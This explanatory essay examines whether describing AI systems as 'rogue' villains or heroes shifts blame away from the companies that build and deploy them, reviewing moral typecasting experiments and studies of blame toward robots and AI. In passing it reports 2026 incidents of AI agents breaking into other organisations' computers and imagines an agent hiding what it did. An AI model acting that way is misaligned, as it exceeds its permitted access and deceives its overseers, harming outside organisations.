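# How people cast AI systems as heroes and villains, and what this does to accountability

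## Moral agents, moral patients and the worry about misplaced blame

When an AI system does something harmful or impressive, people often describe it as a character that acted, saying it "went rogue" or "made a discovery". The psychological theory of moral typecasting holds that people tend to see others either as doers of good and evil or as recipients of it, so the more they see someone in one role, the less they see them in the other. Critics of the AI industry worry that casting a machine as the villain or the hero takes blame away from the organisations that built and deployed it.

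Take an invented case. A hotel lets an AI system handle its bookings. A guest writes in the chat window that she will arrive on Saturday, a day later than planned. The system cancels her whole stay and sells the room to someone else, and she loses her trip. A reporter could put this in either of two ways:

- The hotel's AI agent misread a guest's message, cancelled her trip and sold her room.
- The hotel, using AI software, misread a guest's message, cancelled her trip and sold her room.

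The facts are the same in both versions, but the wording may change whom a reader blames. If the AI agent is the doer, the reader may suspect the software and ask what is wrong with it. If the hotel is the doer, the reader may ask why it let software cancel a stay without asking the guest to confirm. Wording that makes the AI system the doer is called agentive language. Experiments are needed to test whether it changes real readers' judgements, since an example built to make the point is not evidence either way.

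In the software industry, an "agent" is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a reservations database. Calling a system an agent in this technical sense leaves open whether anyone regards it as a moral agent.

### Who can do wrong, and who can suffer it

A moral agent is someone or something that people see as able to do right or wrong, and so as open to blame or praise. A moral patient is someone or something that people think can be wronged or helped. Most adults are both. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) gives the example of a puppy, which is only a patient because people protect it from harm but do not blame it for injustice. People see corporations mainly as agents, with responsibilities and few rights. So the hotel company and its booking software are both plausible wrongdoers, but neither is a convincing victim.

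Philosophers disagree about what makes something a moral agent. Gray and Wegner, in *Moral Typecasting*, list several answers: causing an action, being able to earn blame or praise for it, knowing that it is right or wrong, or being able to intend it. If causing an action is enough, the booking system is a moral agent. If a moral agent must also know that the cancellation was wrong, it is much harder to argue that the system is one. Some disputes over whether an AI system can "really" be at fault are disagreements about which definition to use. The psychological definition avoids these disputes because it concerns only what people see in the system.

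How people see something depends in part on how much mind they attribute to it, which psychologists call mind perception. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) analysed 2,399 completed online surveys. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 pairs of 13 characters on a single question, such as which of the two is more able to feel pain. The characters included a frog, a family dog, a baby, an adult man and woman, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responded to people with its gaze, face, posture and babbling. The surveys covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more.

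The researchers used factor analysis, a method for reducing many ratings to a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions, which they named experience and agency, accounted for 97% of the variation. Experience took in 11 capacities, with hunger, fear, pain and pleasure at the top. Agency took in self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. In the ratings, the robot Kismet had some agency and very little experience, a combination that Gray and Wegner liken to people's view of God.

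Agency and experience were linked to different moral judgements. One survey asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the characters, the answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Another survey asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Roughly, people hold a character more responsible if they think it can plan and exercise control, and are more reluctant to harm it if they think it can feel. This pattern suggests that people would more readily see a machine like Kismet as a culprit than as a victim.

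There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The correlations are based on 13 characters. The agency dimension includes "morality", which Gray and colleagues' survey wording explains as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing, so some link with punishment was built into the measure. The questions were also comparative, so a robot can rank above a frog for punishment even though hardly anyone thinks that punishing a robot makes sense. The result also may not apply to software that can cancel a booking, which is very different from the babbling robot of 2007.

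Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, raised a deeper objection. When they repeated the 2007 study with its original method, they found the same two dimensions. They then asked participants to rate a character, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities, and looked at which capacities went together. Across four studies, the capacities fell into three groups: body (hunger, pain, tiredness), heart (guilt, pride, embarrassment) and mind (remembering, seeing, making choices, working toward a goal).

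The 2007 study counted telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint as part of agency, but later work grouped them with guilt and pride, apart from choosing and pursuing goals. This matters for AI because someone could think a booking system very good at remembering, choosing and pursuing a goal without thinking that it knows right from wrong. The 2007 result makes the step from "this thing can plan" to "this thing is to blame" look more automatic than it may be. Agency and experience still seem to describe fairly well how people compare beings, which is what the 2007 surveys asked them to do.

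People seem comfortable with machines that plan and act. In a small experiment, Gray and Wegner (2012, *Feeling robots and human zombies*) gave 45 participants one of three descriptions of a supercomputer. Participants found a computer that had self-control and could plan ahead about as unnerving as an ordinary powerful one (1.36 against 1.22 on a five-point scale). They found a computer that felt hunger and fear much more unnerving (3.27).

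### Four meanings of "responsible"

Saying that the booking system was responsible for the lost trip may mean only that it caused the loss, as a storm might have, or it may mean that the system is to blame. Blame is the moral judgement that someone is at fault for a harm, and it usually depends on what they intended, knew or should have foreseen. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty for it. Accountability means having to explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences.

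Legal liability and moral blame often occur separately. The hotel may owe the guest a refund even if nobody who works there did anything blameworthy. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports law professor Paul Ohm's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Ohm does not regard the actions of AI agents as independent of their creators, but he told the senators that hacking laws are poorly suited to holding those creators liable. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, requires that a person gained access intentionally. On this view, a company could deserve blame for a break-in by its agent and still escape liability under that statute.

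Machines are especially ill-suited to being held accountable. Trent (2026) points out in *Don't Blame the Bot* that nobody can fire an AI agent, and that it cannot explain itself to a regulator or absorb the cost of a mistake. It can cause harm, and people may well blame it, but they will not get an explanation or a remedy from it, and the hotel's guest will still have lost money.

"The humans behind the AI" is also too vague, because several parties stand behind most systems. The developer builds the system, the deployer (here the hotel) puts it to work, the user gives it the immediate task, and the victim suffers the harm. In the hotel case, the guest is both user and victim because she typed the message herself. If a receptionist had typed it for her, the receptionist would have been the user. The distinction matters because critics are concerned with different parties, and blame might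 shift away from one but not another. Trent is addressing deployers, the firms that switch on an agent and then disown what it does. Most of the complaints about "rogue" AI in 2026 concern developers, whose agents had got into other organisations' computers during training and testing.

### The blame-shifting argument

No single critic sets out the whole argument. Reconstructed from what several of them have written, it has five premises:

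1. People treat the AI system itself as a moral agent.
2. News reports and company statements that make the system the doer strengthen this tendency.
3. The blame that people give to the system comes off the blame they give to the organisations behind it.
4. That shift weakens the accountability of those organisations.
5. The same way of talking turns regulators from the conduct of organisations to the supposed character of the system.

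The conclusion is that calling AI a hero or a villain weakens the accountability of the organisations that build and deploy it. Premises 1 to 4 form a chain, and premise 2 is the step that explains why wording matters. Premise 5 supports the conclusion separately, and it could hold even if the public blamed companies as much as ever.

The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that treating AI as a moral agent makes people forget that it is a tool built by parties with interests of their own, and so helps its creators dodge responsibility. Anika Collier Navaroli writes in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* that journalists who borrow the companies' humanising language add to a loss of accountability that the companies began. The journalist Eoin Higgins agrees, and argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) that the word "rogue"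 gives firms such as OpenAI a way out of their duty to restrain their agents. Higgins adds that such language has led to a deep misunderstanding of the risk and how to address it.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, shares this complaint. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson described humanising talk about AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

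People see benefactors, like villains, as moral agents, so a system praised for brilliant discoveries may be a more believable culprit when something goes wrong. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, adds a commercial motive, arguing that talk of AI's unprecedented power inspires the kind of awe that attracts funding, while the makers avoid accountability in ways that are not new.

Many people think "rogue" describes something real, and the critics' own writing gives them some support. Higgins objects that the word implies an independent decision to do something prohibited, and he sees no sign that OpenAI had prohibited its agents from hacking. His objection is factual, so different facts would answer it. Trent rejects the excuse, but observes that programmers used to give software both a goal and a method, whereas people who use an agent supply the goal and often leave the method to the system.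 If the system then picks a harmful method that nobody chose, "the hotel cancelled her trip" leaves out something a reader would want to know. The five premises concern a label's effect, which is a separate matter from its accuracy, because a true description can still excuse a company and a silly one can be harmless.

### What would count as evidence

Remarks like "the AI did it" are not enough to support premise 1, since people also say that the car refused to start. It would be better evidence if people who read a case like the hotel's rated the system as at fault or deserving punishment, and rated it higher than a simpler machine that did the same damage. If they only call the system the cause, or stop blaming it as soon as someone mentions a company, the premise is false or much weaker than the critics suppose.

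Testing premise 2 requires an experiment that randomly assigns readers to one of two versions of a report, with the same facts but different wording. It also requires counting how often reporters use the tested phrase without naming the company beside it, because a phrase with a strong effect matters little if they rarely do so.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which moral typecasting does not establish. The theory implies that a system cast as a villain will look less like a victim, but not that a second villain must look better. People blame both the hired killer and the client, for example. The useful comparison is between how much people blame a company when harm comes through an AI system and how much they blame it when the same harm comes through an employee or ordinary software. Separate ratings for each party are a fairer test than asking respondents to divide 100 points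 of blame, because any points given to the system would leave fewer for everyone else.

Monroy makes a rival prediction in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warning companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. If he is right, casting the system as a villain makes its owner look worse.

Survey ratings cannot show whether premise 4 is true, because a company's popularity does not determine how much it pays. The test is whether refunds, fines, court judgments and compulsory disclosures have been lighter or slower where people came to accept the "rogue AI" story. Evidence that companies try to use this language as a shield does not show that it protects them. Ferguson has not accepted it as one. According to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), he suggested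 that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks should be liable for any harm.

Testing premise 5 means examining bills, hearings and enforcement orders, and whom they bind. Rules about what an AI system may do usually bind the company that runs it, so attention to the system's behaviour does not by itself support the premise. The premise would need cases in which regulators focused on the system's character and dropped duties they would otherwise have placed on the organisation. This is the most difficult of the five premises to test because it is hard to observe what regulators would otherwise have done.

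## Moral typecasting: the experiments and how well they hold up

Moral typecasting predicts who attracts blame and who escapes it. Critics of "rogue AI" stories could use some of these predictions, but the evidence for them comes from a series of mostly small experiments about human characters.

Gray and Wegner start from the observation that a moral act involves two parties. A missing object counts as stolen only if someone took it and someone else lost by it. Without a thief, the owner has merely mislaid the thing. From this they build the theory in three steps:

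1. A moral act has two roles, agent and patient.
2. Someone who sees a person in one role tends not to see that person in the other. Heroes and villains therefore seem less sensitive to pain, and victims seem less to blame for what they do.
3. People give the complementary role to whoever stands opposite. Beside a victim, a neutral person looks more capable of right and wrong. Beside a hero or a villain, the same person looks more vulnerable.

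The theory predicts that the impression lasts, so someone once seen as a villain still seems hard to hurt in an unrelated scene. Its least intuitive claim is that heroes and villains belong to the same category.

The theory has to be reconciled with the 2007 surveys of mind perception, in which agency and experience came out as independent dimensions. Gray and Wegner reply that the same ratings also fit axes rotated by 45 degrees. One axis is then the sum of agency and experience, roughly how much mind something has, and the other is the difference between them, with a robot towards one end and a baby towards the other. Researchers can rotate any two-factor result in this way, so the rotation shows only that the surveys are compatible with typecasting, and the evidence for the theory has to come from the experiments.

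### The 2009 experiments

Gray and Wegner ran seven numbered studies, several of them in parts, on people they approached in dining halls, shopping centres, train stations and similar places on and near a university campus. In Study 1a, 69 people read that Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Pictures showed each of them as either 5 or 25 years old. Participants thought Sam was less responsible and had acted less intentionally when he was pictured as a child. They also thought Roger would feel more pain from the cut when he was the child. These results are consistent with the theory, but also with what nearly everyone already believes about five-year-olds.

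Study 1b has the same weakness. It compared an ordinary man with a man with a severe intellectual disability. The 60 participants rated the disabled man as more sensitive to pain and pleasure (5.83 against 4.28 on a seven-point scale) and less responsible for the same crimes and rescues (4.25 against 5.54).

Study 2 introduced heroes and villains. Thirty-eight participants imagined 14 people, including the Dalai Lama, Hitler, Britney Spears, a network administrator and an orphan, each stepping barefoot on a piece of glass. The more blame or praise a person deserved, the less pain participants expected them to feel (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation hardly changed when the researchers left out the heroes or the villains.

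Famous people differ in many ways, so Study 3 varied one thing at a time about two otherwise similar men, Michael and Jeffrey. In the heroic version, both work for a company whose new chief executive wants to scrap its green policies. Jeffrey walks out of a meeting in protest and Michael follows him. Later, scalding coffee spills on both. Fifty participants judged who felt more pain, on a scale from 1 (definitely Michael) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey), with 4 for "can't decide". The average was 3.16, so on average participants thought Jeffrey, who led the protest, felt less pain.

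In the villainous version, Jeffrey leads a push for polluting policies and fires an employee who objects, while Michael goes along with it. The 42 participants averaged 3.64, which is in the same direction but only about a third of a point from neutral. The researchers also tested the reverse effect by telling 78 people that Jeffrey was genetically less sensitive to pain than Michael. These participants held Jeffrey slightly more responsible for a car theft the two men had committed together (4.41).

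Study 4a is the most relevant to machines because it separates doing something wrong from merely taking the initiative. Jeffrey persuades Michael either to leave a restaurant without paying or to book particular flights for a business trip. The 103 participants thought Jeffrey acted about equally intentionally in both stories. They expected him to feel less pain than Michael from a fall after the unpaid meal (3.47), but about the same pain after the flights (4.09). If this carries over to software, people will typecast an AI system only if they see it as doing right or wrong, not simply because it plans and acts.

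Study 5 tested whether the impression lasts. In it, 101 people read a story in which Jeffrey hides a vial of cocaine in Michael's desk and gets him fired. When they then read that each man had short-changed a waitress, they blamed Jeffrey more, but only by about a quarter of a point.

Study 6 tested the third step of the theory, which concerns how one person's role affects the way people see the person opposite. In its scenario, David, a science teacher, shares a train compartment with either a decorated Red Cross pilot or a frightened boy on his way to an orphanage. Terrorists board the train and torture everyone, and the passengers eventually overthrow them. The 76 participants rated David as more sensitive to pain when he sat beside the pilot than beside the boy (2.07 against 1.54 on a four-point scale). They also considered him less responsible for the revolt when the pilot was there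 (2.07 against 2.46).

In Study 7, 82 participants imagined a drug that causes a few minutes of pain or, for half of them, pleasure. For every pairing of seven characters, they divided three tablets between the two. The serial killer Ted Bundy got the most pain, but Mother Teresa and the Dalai Lama came next, ahead of a schoolteacher and a radiology technician. An orphan and a rape victim got the least. One participant explained giving the Dalai Lama the painful tablets by writing, "With all he's done, I figure he can take the pain." For pleasure, the order was reversed.

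This result has other possible explanations. The instructions reminded participants that some people may be more sensitive than others, which steered them towards thinking about sensitivity. People may also expect a saint to volunteer for pain so that someone else is spared, and this has little to do with how much the saint can feel.

Most of the differences in these studies are small, and the designs are good at detecting small differences. Gray and Wegner explain that they often had participants compare two characters directly because the method is sensitive, and that some effects had been harder to see in pretests without it. They also worried that participants could guess what the experimenters hoped to find. Comparing two characters may be less artificial with AI than elsewhere, since a reader of a story about the hotel's booking software does have two candidates for blame.

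### Past suffering, past good deeds and blame

Many of the 2009 studies mainly measured pain, while the worry about AI concerns blame. Gray and Wegner addressed blame in a 2011 paper, *To escape blame, don't be a hero—Be a victim*. Gray and Schein (2011) describe this research for trial lawyers in *When Your Life is on the Line, Be a Victim*.

In one experiment, a man named George gives $100 to charity every week, has a cruel boss who steals $100 from him every week, or spends $100 every week on groceries and other expenses. In each version, he then keeps $10 that fell from a woman's purse. Participants gave the victimised George less blame and less punishment than the other two. They blamed the charitable George no less than the ordinary one.

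Another experiment used a story about two restaurant cooks who ignore a customer's request for a salad without peanuts and nearly kill her. Participants had to fire one of them. They usually spared a cook who had once been hit by a drunk driver and had since recovered. They usually fired a cook who had founded a charity in college, even when the other cook had an unremarkable past. In a variant of the dropped-money story, participants blamed the Dalai Lama more than a schoolteacher, and the schoolteacher more than an orphan.

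Memory followed a similar pattern. Participants read about a businessman's morning, which included keeping a stranger's $10, and five minutes later listed five things they remembered. Fewer of them mentioned the theft if the story opened by saying that a drunk driver had once hit the man. If it opened with his volunteer work, they listed the theft earlier.

The evidence that suffering lowers blame is stronger than the evidence that virtue raises it. George's charity did not count against him; it only failed to help. The cook's charity did count against him, but participants had to choose someone to fire, so a slight preference would have been enough. The Dalai Lama result may only show that people hold a religious leader to a higher standard. It is safer to conclude that good deeds do not earn forgiveness once guilt is clear. In HealthDay's *'Heroes' Judged Harshly for Bad Behavior, Study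 Finds*, Gray described the psychological distance between hero and villain as quite small and the distance between villain and victim as wide.

Gray and Schein add several limits. Good deeds can help an accused person while their guilt is unclear, because people then read the facts more charitably. Claiming to be a victim can backfire if the claim seems insincere, the harm was minor, or the person seems to have brought it on themselves. It may also fail if the crime is horrific enough. They cite two British boys who tortured and murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993 and were tried as adults.

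### Attempts at replication

Many Labs 2 (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated published findings across many samples and settings, retested one of the effects Gray and Wegner reported in 2009. People held an adult more responsible for harming a baby than a baby for harming an adult. The difference was 0.95 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 in the original study. The result is solid, but anyone who thinks babies do not know what they are doing would predict it without a theory of typecasting, and it provides very little evidence about heroes and villains. The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science group, records no other attempt to repeat Gray and Wegner's 2009 work.

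A more demanding test began in Hong Kong around 2020. In *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect*, Xiao planned larger repeats of the 2009 experiments under Gilad Feldman's supervision. A journal reviews the design of a registered report before anyone collects the data, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. Xiao's poster for the project, *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, says a replication was needed because the original studies had too few participants, relied on single questions, and had not fully tested the claim that good and evil doers produce the same effect. Xiao also wanted to find out whether typecasting applies to groups as well as individuals, which would have helped explain how people judge companies.

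No results seem to have appeared. The abstract has blanks where they should go. The study is not listed among the publications on the University of Vienna's *Qinyu Xiao, B.A. M.Phil* page or on Xiao's *Research* page, which also includes unfinished work. This isn't evidence against the theory, since projects lapse for many reasons, but it means the experiments most relevant to hero and villain labels still come largely from the original team.

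### Do wrongdoers seem more capable, or less?

The most serious empirical challenge to moral typecasting comes from research on dehumanisation, the tendency to see others as lacking human qualities such as reason and civility. According to this research, people who hear about a cruel act conclude that the person who did it has little self-control or good sense. Typecasting seems to imply the opposite, since it holds that people see wrongdoers as agents.

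In *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016) tested the two accounts against each other in six studies. In the first, 60 Americans read about John, a 23-year-old who either mugs people at night, feeds and shelters them, or works in retail. They rated him on seven capacities from the 2007 agency dimension, such as planning and working towards goals. On a seven-point scale, the benevolent John averaged 5.95, the shop worker 5.06 and the mugger 3.35.

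Khamitov and colleagues tried to rule out dislike as an alternative explanation. In one study, John was a taxi driver who either tortured stray animals, delivered meals to the needy or played the guitar. The torturer still scored lower on the seven capacities after they adjusted statistically for how much participants liked him. In a further study, they tried to create a likeable wrongdoer and an unlikeable benefactor. They only partly succeeded, because participants still liked the wrongdoer less, but agency ratings were more closely related to harmfulness than to likeability.

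In the third study, 98 people read about Initrode, a fictional cigarette company. Some read that its cigarettes were harsh and led to more lung cancer, some that they were light and led to less, and some read nothing about the degree of harm. Participants credited the company with more agency when its cigarettes were light than in the other two versions, which they rated about the same. The effect was much weaker than in the study of the mugger, and even the least harmful version of Initrode still sold cigarettes. The study is therefore weak evidence that people see harmful companies as less capable.

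*Observing Social Exclusion Leads to Dehumanizing the Victim* (2015) reports a similar result for perpetrators. People who watched one player exclude another rated the excluder as having less agency than a control player, and the excluded player as having slightly more. This is nearly the opposite of what typecasting would predict.

Much of this conflict comes from two meanings of "agency". Gray and Wegner mostly measured whether people thought someone had acted intentionally and deserved blame or praise. Khamitov and colleagues measured whether people thought someone could plan, remember and exercise self-control. They note that blame does not require much of these capacities, since people blame someone who lashes out on impulse. The mugger can therefore be a moral agent, open to blame, while seeming less able to plan, remember and exercise self-control. The six studies undermine the idea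 that people must see a mind as capable before they will condemn it, but they do not show that villains escape blame.

One of their results poses a different problem for typecasting. They asked how far John deserved protection from harm. The mugger scored 4.02, but the benevolent John scored 6.12, about the same as the shop worker's 5.89. If people see both heroes and villains as agents rather than patients, the good John might also be expected to score lower than the shop worker. The result doesn't directly contradict typecasting, because deserving protection differs from being sensitive to pain, but it suggests that the hero's supposed disadvantage may be limited.

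### Is morality always a matter of two?

Arico (2012), in *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting*, argues that the pairing of agent and patient is too narrow to account for all of morality, or even all of moral psychology. He also argues that the experiments do not show the two roles to be mutually exclusive, and that other features of the characters may explain the differences in the results.

Replies to the charge that the theory is too narrow appeal to what people imagine. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) concede that the two-role picture may seem too spare, but compare it to a Picasso sketch, in which a few lines give the structure of something much richer. *Two Minds vs Two Philosophies* discusses a story about a prince who breaks a rule in his dealings with an orphan, Viola. The facts allow that he is secretly adopting her, yet readers feel that she is going to suffer. In *The Psychologist*,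 Schein and Gray make a similar argument about acts that other cultures condemn but outsiders see as harmless. In their view, people find harm in many kinds of wrongdoing and fill it in where it seems to be missing. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* accordingly defines harm in terms of what people perceive.

This makes the theory more flexible, but if people who condemn an act without a victim must be imagining one, it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample. The claim is still testable, because researchers can ask people whether they see a victim. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (2021) raises the related problem that the theory sets fixed conditions for what counts as immoral, while decades of research have found that people's categories shift with context.

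For AI, Arico's doubts about the characters matter more than the dispute about narrowness, because most of the incidents that worry people have an obvious victim. A Red Cross pilot who has braved war zones is plausibly tougher than an orphan for reasons unrelated to morality, and almost anyone sitting next to him would look soft. Study 3 largely avoids this problem, since Michael and Jeffrey differ in only one respect. But a man who leads a walkout may still seem bolder than one who follows, and people may mistake boldness for toughness.

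Arico also seems right about mutual exclusivity. Gray and Wegner wrote that a villain "cannot suddenly transform into a victim", but shifts of a third of a point support little more than a tendency. In their discussion, they make the milder claim that agency and patiency (the capacity to receive right and wrong) may be "two distinct but overlapping dimensions".

### What the theory predicts for AI

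Nobody in these experiments judged an AI system, so every prediction about AI is an inference from results about people and, in one case, a cigarette company. The predictions also assume that people will see an AI system as a moral agent.

If these findings do apply to AI, readers who see the hotel's booking system as a villain would probably blame it and feel very little sympathy for it. Calling it a hero probably wouldn't protect it. If the hotel had boasted a month earlier that the system had found rooms for guests stranded by a storm, readers would probably blame it for the cancelled trip at least as much as they would have without the boast. Similarly, a developer that advertises its medical discoveries would probably get little leniency once it is clearly at fault. A hero label may help a company most while the facts are still in dispute, and in AI incidents it can take weeks to establish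 who did what.

A company would gain most by appearing as the victim of its own system. The hotel could point out that its software had lost it customers and damaged its reputation. But the limits that Gray and Schein describe apply here, because a hotel that chose the software and let it cancel stays without confirmation helped cause the trouble. A deployer that can show the developer misled it has a more believable claim, and an outside firm has a better one still if someone else's agent broke into its computers. The 2011 experiments also dealt with past suffering unrelated to the later misdeed, so their results may not apply to a company that presents itself as the victim of the same incident it is answering for.

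Of the studies in this research, Study 6 comes closest to showing a mechanism for shifting blame. Participants saw David as less responsible for the revolt when he sat beside an impressive agent, a pilot. By analogy, a company might look less responsible beside a powerful and wilful AI system. The analogy is loose because participants were giving credit for a brave act and because David, unlike a company with its AI system, had not built the pilot or sent him onto the train. The theory also predicts this effect only for a neutral party, and readers who already distrust a technology company do not see it as neutral.

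The same study suggests that the way a report describes the victim can affect how much blame others receive. David seemed more responsible beside the orphan, so a report that dwells on the guest's ruined holiday should increase the blame on whoever it presents as the doer. The extra blame may go to the software or the hotel, depending on which one the report casts in that role.

On the dehumanisation account, by contrast, people who learn that the booking system cancelled a trip for no good reason may decide that it is stupid rather than wicked, and rate its planning and self-control lower than before. Khamitov and colleagues found that people deny agency to wrongdoers mainly because of what they infer from the wrongdoers' behaviour, and less because they want to see them punished. A harm that looks pointless should therefore lower the ratings more than one that looks calculated, such as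 an agent hiding what it did. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate the same system with and without the cancellation. If the ratings fall, people would be seeing the system as a defective product rather than a villain, and they are used to blaming companies for defective products.

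## Do people see AI systems as moral agents?

The blame-shifting argument assumes that people treat the AI system itself as a moral agent. Experiments about muggers, pilots and cooks cannot test this assumption, because nobody doubts that a person can do right or wrong. Studies of machines suggest that it is true in a weak form. Many people assign some blame for a harm to a robot or AI system, and more than they would to a simpler machine, but in most of these studies they blame the people and companies involved more than the machine.

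### How people rate 14 AI systems

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. The AI systems included ChatGPT, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Tesla's Full Self-Driving car, and the other entities ranged from a rock and an ant to a corporation and an adult human. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards.

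Each participant saw a random half of the list, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity, and answered eight questions about each one on a scale from 0 to 100. Two questions measured agency (making plans, self-control) and two measured experience (pain, pleasure). Two more measured moral agency, by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. The last two measured moral patiency, by asking how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

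| Rating (0 to 100) | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robotic puppy (21.9) | Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy (39.4) | 93.7 |
| Experience | Roomba (4.9) | Jennie (16.9) | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Roomba (23.2) | Tesla Full Self-Driving car (54.6) | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba (18.4) | Jennie (35.9) | 95.4 |

Participants thought the AI systems could plan a little but feel almost nothing. They rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. They rated the systems higher on moral agency, with more variation between systems. The Tesla scored highest, level with a chimpanzee but well below a corporation. It was followed by Wysa, a mental health chatbot; the humanoid robot Sophia; and Replika, a companion chatbot. ChatGPT was level with a cat, which few people think can be wicked, so its score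 was far below what a villain's would be.

Perceived mind explains only a small part of these ratings. Agency and experience together accounted for 11% of the variation in the AI systems' moral agency. Cicero, for example, scored highest on agency but third-lowest on moral agency, above only the Roomba and the game-playing program AlphaZero. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people also consider what harm a system could do, since a car can kill someone and a mental health chatbot can hurt a vulnerable user. If that is right, people should see the hotel's booking system as less of a moral agent than a self-driving car, because a cancelled trip is much less harmful than a crash.

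The questions also leave some doubt about whom participants had in mind. Someone who says it would be very wrong for a Tesla to hurt a person may be thinking of the company. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot fully separate an AI system from its makers. A supplementary analysis led them to doubt that this explains the results, but they did not ask participants to rate the makers separately.

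These ratings predate the 2026 reports of AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers, and no comparable survey from that year seems to have appeared. Greater familiarity with AI could well have raised the ratings since. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people credited ChatGPT with more agency and experience after seeing its answers to three short prompts.

### Robots against plainer machines

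Asking people to assign blame for a particular accident is a more direct test than asking them for ratings in the abstract. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2024) compared robots with plainer machines by changing little more than what the machine was called. In their first experiment, 145 people read short accounts of accidents in factories, hospitals and other settings. In one, either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" is moving a metal rod along a production line when the rod impales a worker's shoulder.

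Participants saw more agency in the robots than in the machines and blamed the robots more. Each difference was about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. A second experiment, with 143 people, gave similar results. Participants in that experiment saw almost no capacity for feeling in either the robots or the machines, so perceived feeling cannot explain the extra blame.

In a third experiment, 282 people read about a military robot that fires its machine gun during a raid in which a girl is fatally wounded. They blamed a sophisticated version of the robot more than a basic one (average ratings of 3.53 and 2.95), but both averages were below the scale's midpoint of 4. They blamed the commanding officer more than either robot, with an average of about 5 whichever version was used.

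These experiments give the first premise some support, because the accidents were the same and only the description of the machine changed. But the label's effects are small. One of the three blame questions in the first two experiments asked whether the machine "caused this accident to happen", so part of the difference may reflect judgments about cause rather than fault.

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) reports a larger effect with a simpler kind of AI. In the study, 746 people read a story about a driver whose car has an AI-powered warning system. The system was either active or inactive, and the driver either crashed or avoided the crash. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the system were responsible, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

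When the car crashed, participants rated an active system 47 points more responsible than an inactive one, and rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the system had been active. When the driver avoided the crash, the active system scored 137 points higher than the inactive one, which put it level with the driver. So the AI got much more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one. The ratings did not depend on whether the system spoke or only made the steering wheel vibrate, which suggests that a humanlike voice did not cause the effect.

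The 47-point rise started from a very low base. After a crash, the inactive system scored 143 points below the driver. Because the scale stops at 100, the inactive system must have scored −43 or lower, so the active system can have reached about neutral at most. On average, participants went from firmly denying that the AI was responsible for the crash to being undecided or doubtful.

Longin and colleagues then gave the crash story to another 194 people, but with a warning system that did not use AI. This time, participants did not hold the device more responsible when it was active. They did rate the driver as 17 points less responsible, but this drop was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The study is therefore better evidence that people hold AI partly responsible than that AI reduces drivers' perceived responsibility more than other devices do.

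### Robots against people and companies

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people attribute a guilty mind to a machine. In law, a guilty mind is a state such as knowing that an act will cause harm or wanting it to. The 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who uses a new fertiliser on a farming company's potato fields and pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. In some versions a dry season left many local people seriously ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

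Participants thought the act equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot had done it. Blame depended mostly on whether Jarvis had known about the risk, and when the robot had known, its average blame rating was above the midpoint of the scale. The robot still got somewhat less blame than the human and the company in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome. In an earlier draft, Stuart and Kneer had predicted that people would blame the robot least. They had also expected people to be more reluctant to say that the robot knew what it was doing, but overall, participants attributed similar knowledge to all three.

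The oddest result is that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone is hurt, people want to find a human who can answer for it, so they are less willing to settle for blaming a machine. If so, this would be good for accountability, because people would blame the system less in the cases where blame matters most.

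The evidence for it is thin, however. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the risk and was not significant when it did not. The Munich result points the same way, but it makes a different comparison, between credit and blame. Stuart and Kneer also review a study of self-driving cars that found the opposite. People blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for the same accident, and the gap grew as the harm became more severe.

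### Is "I blame the AI" a moral judgement?

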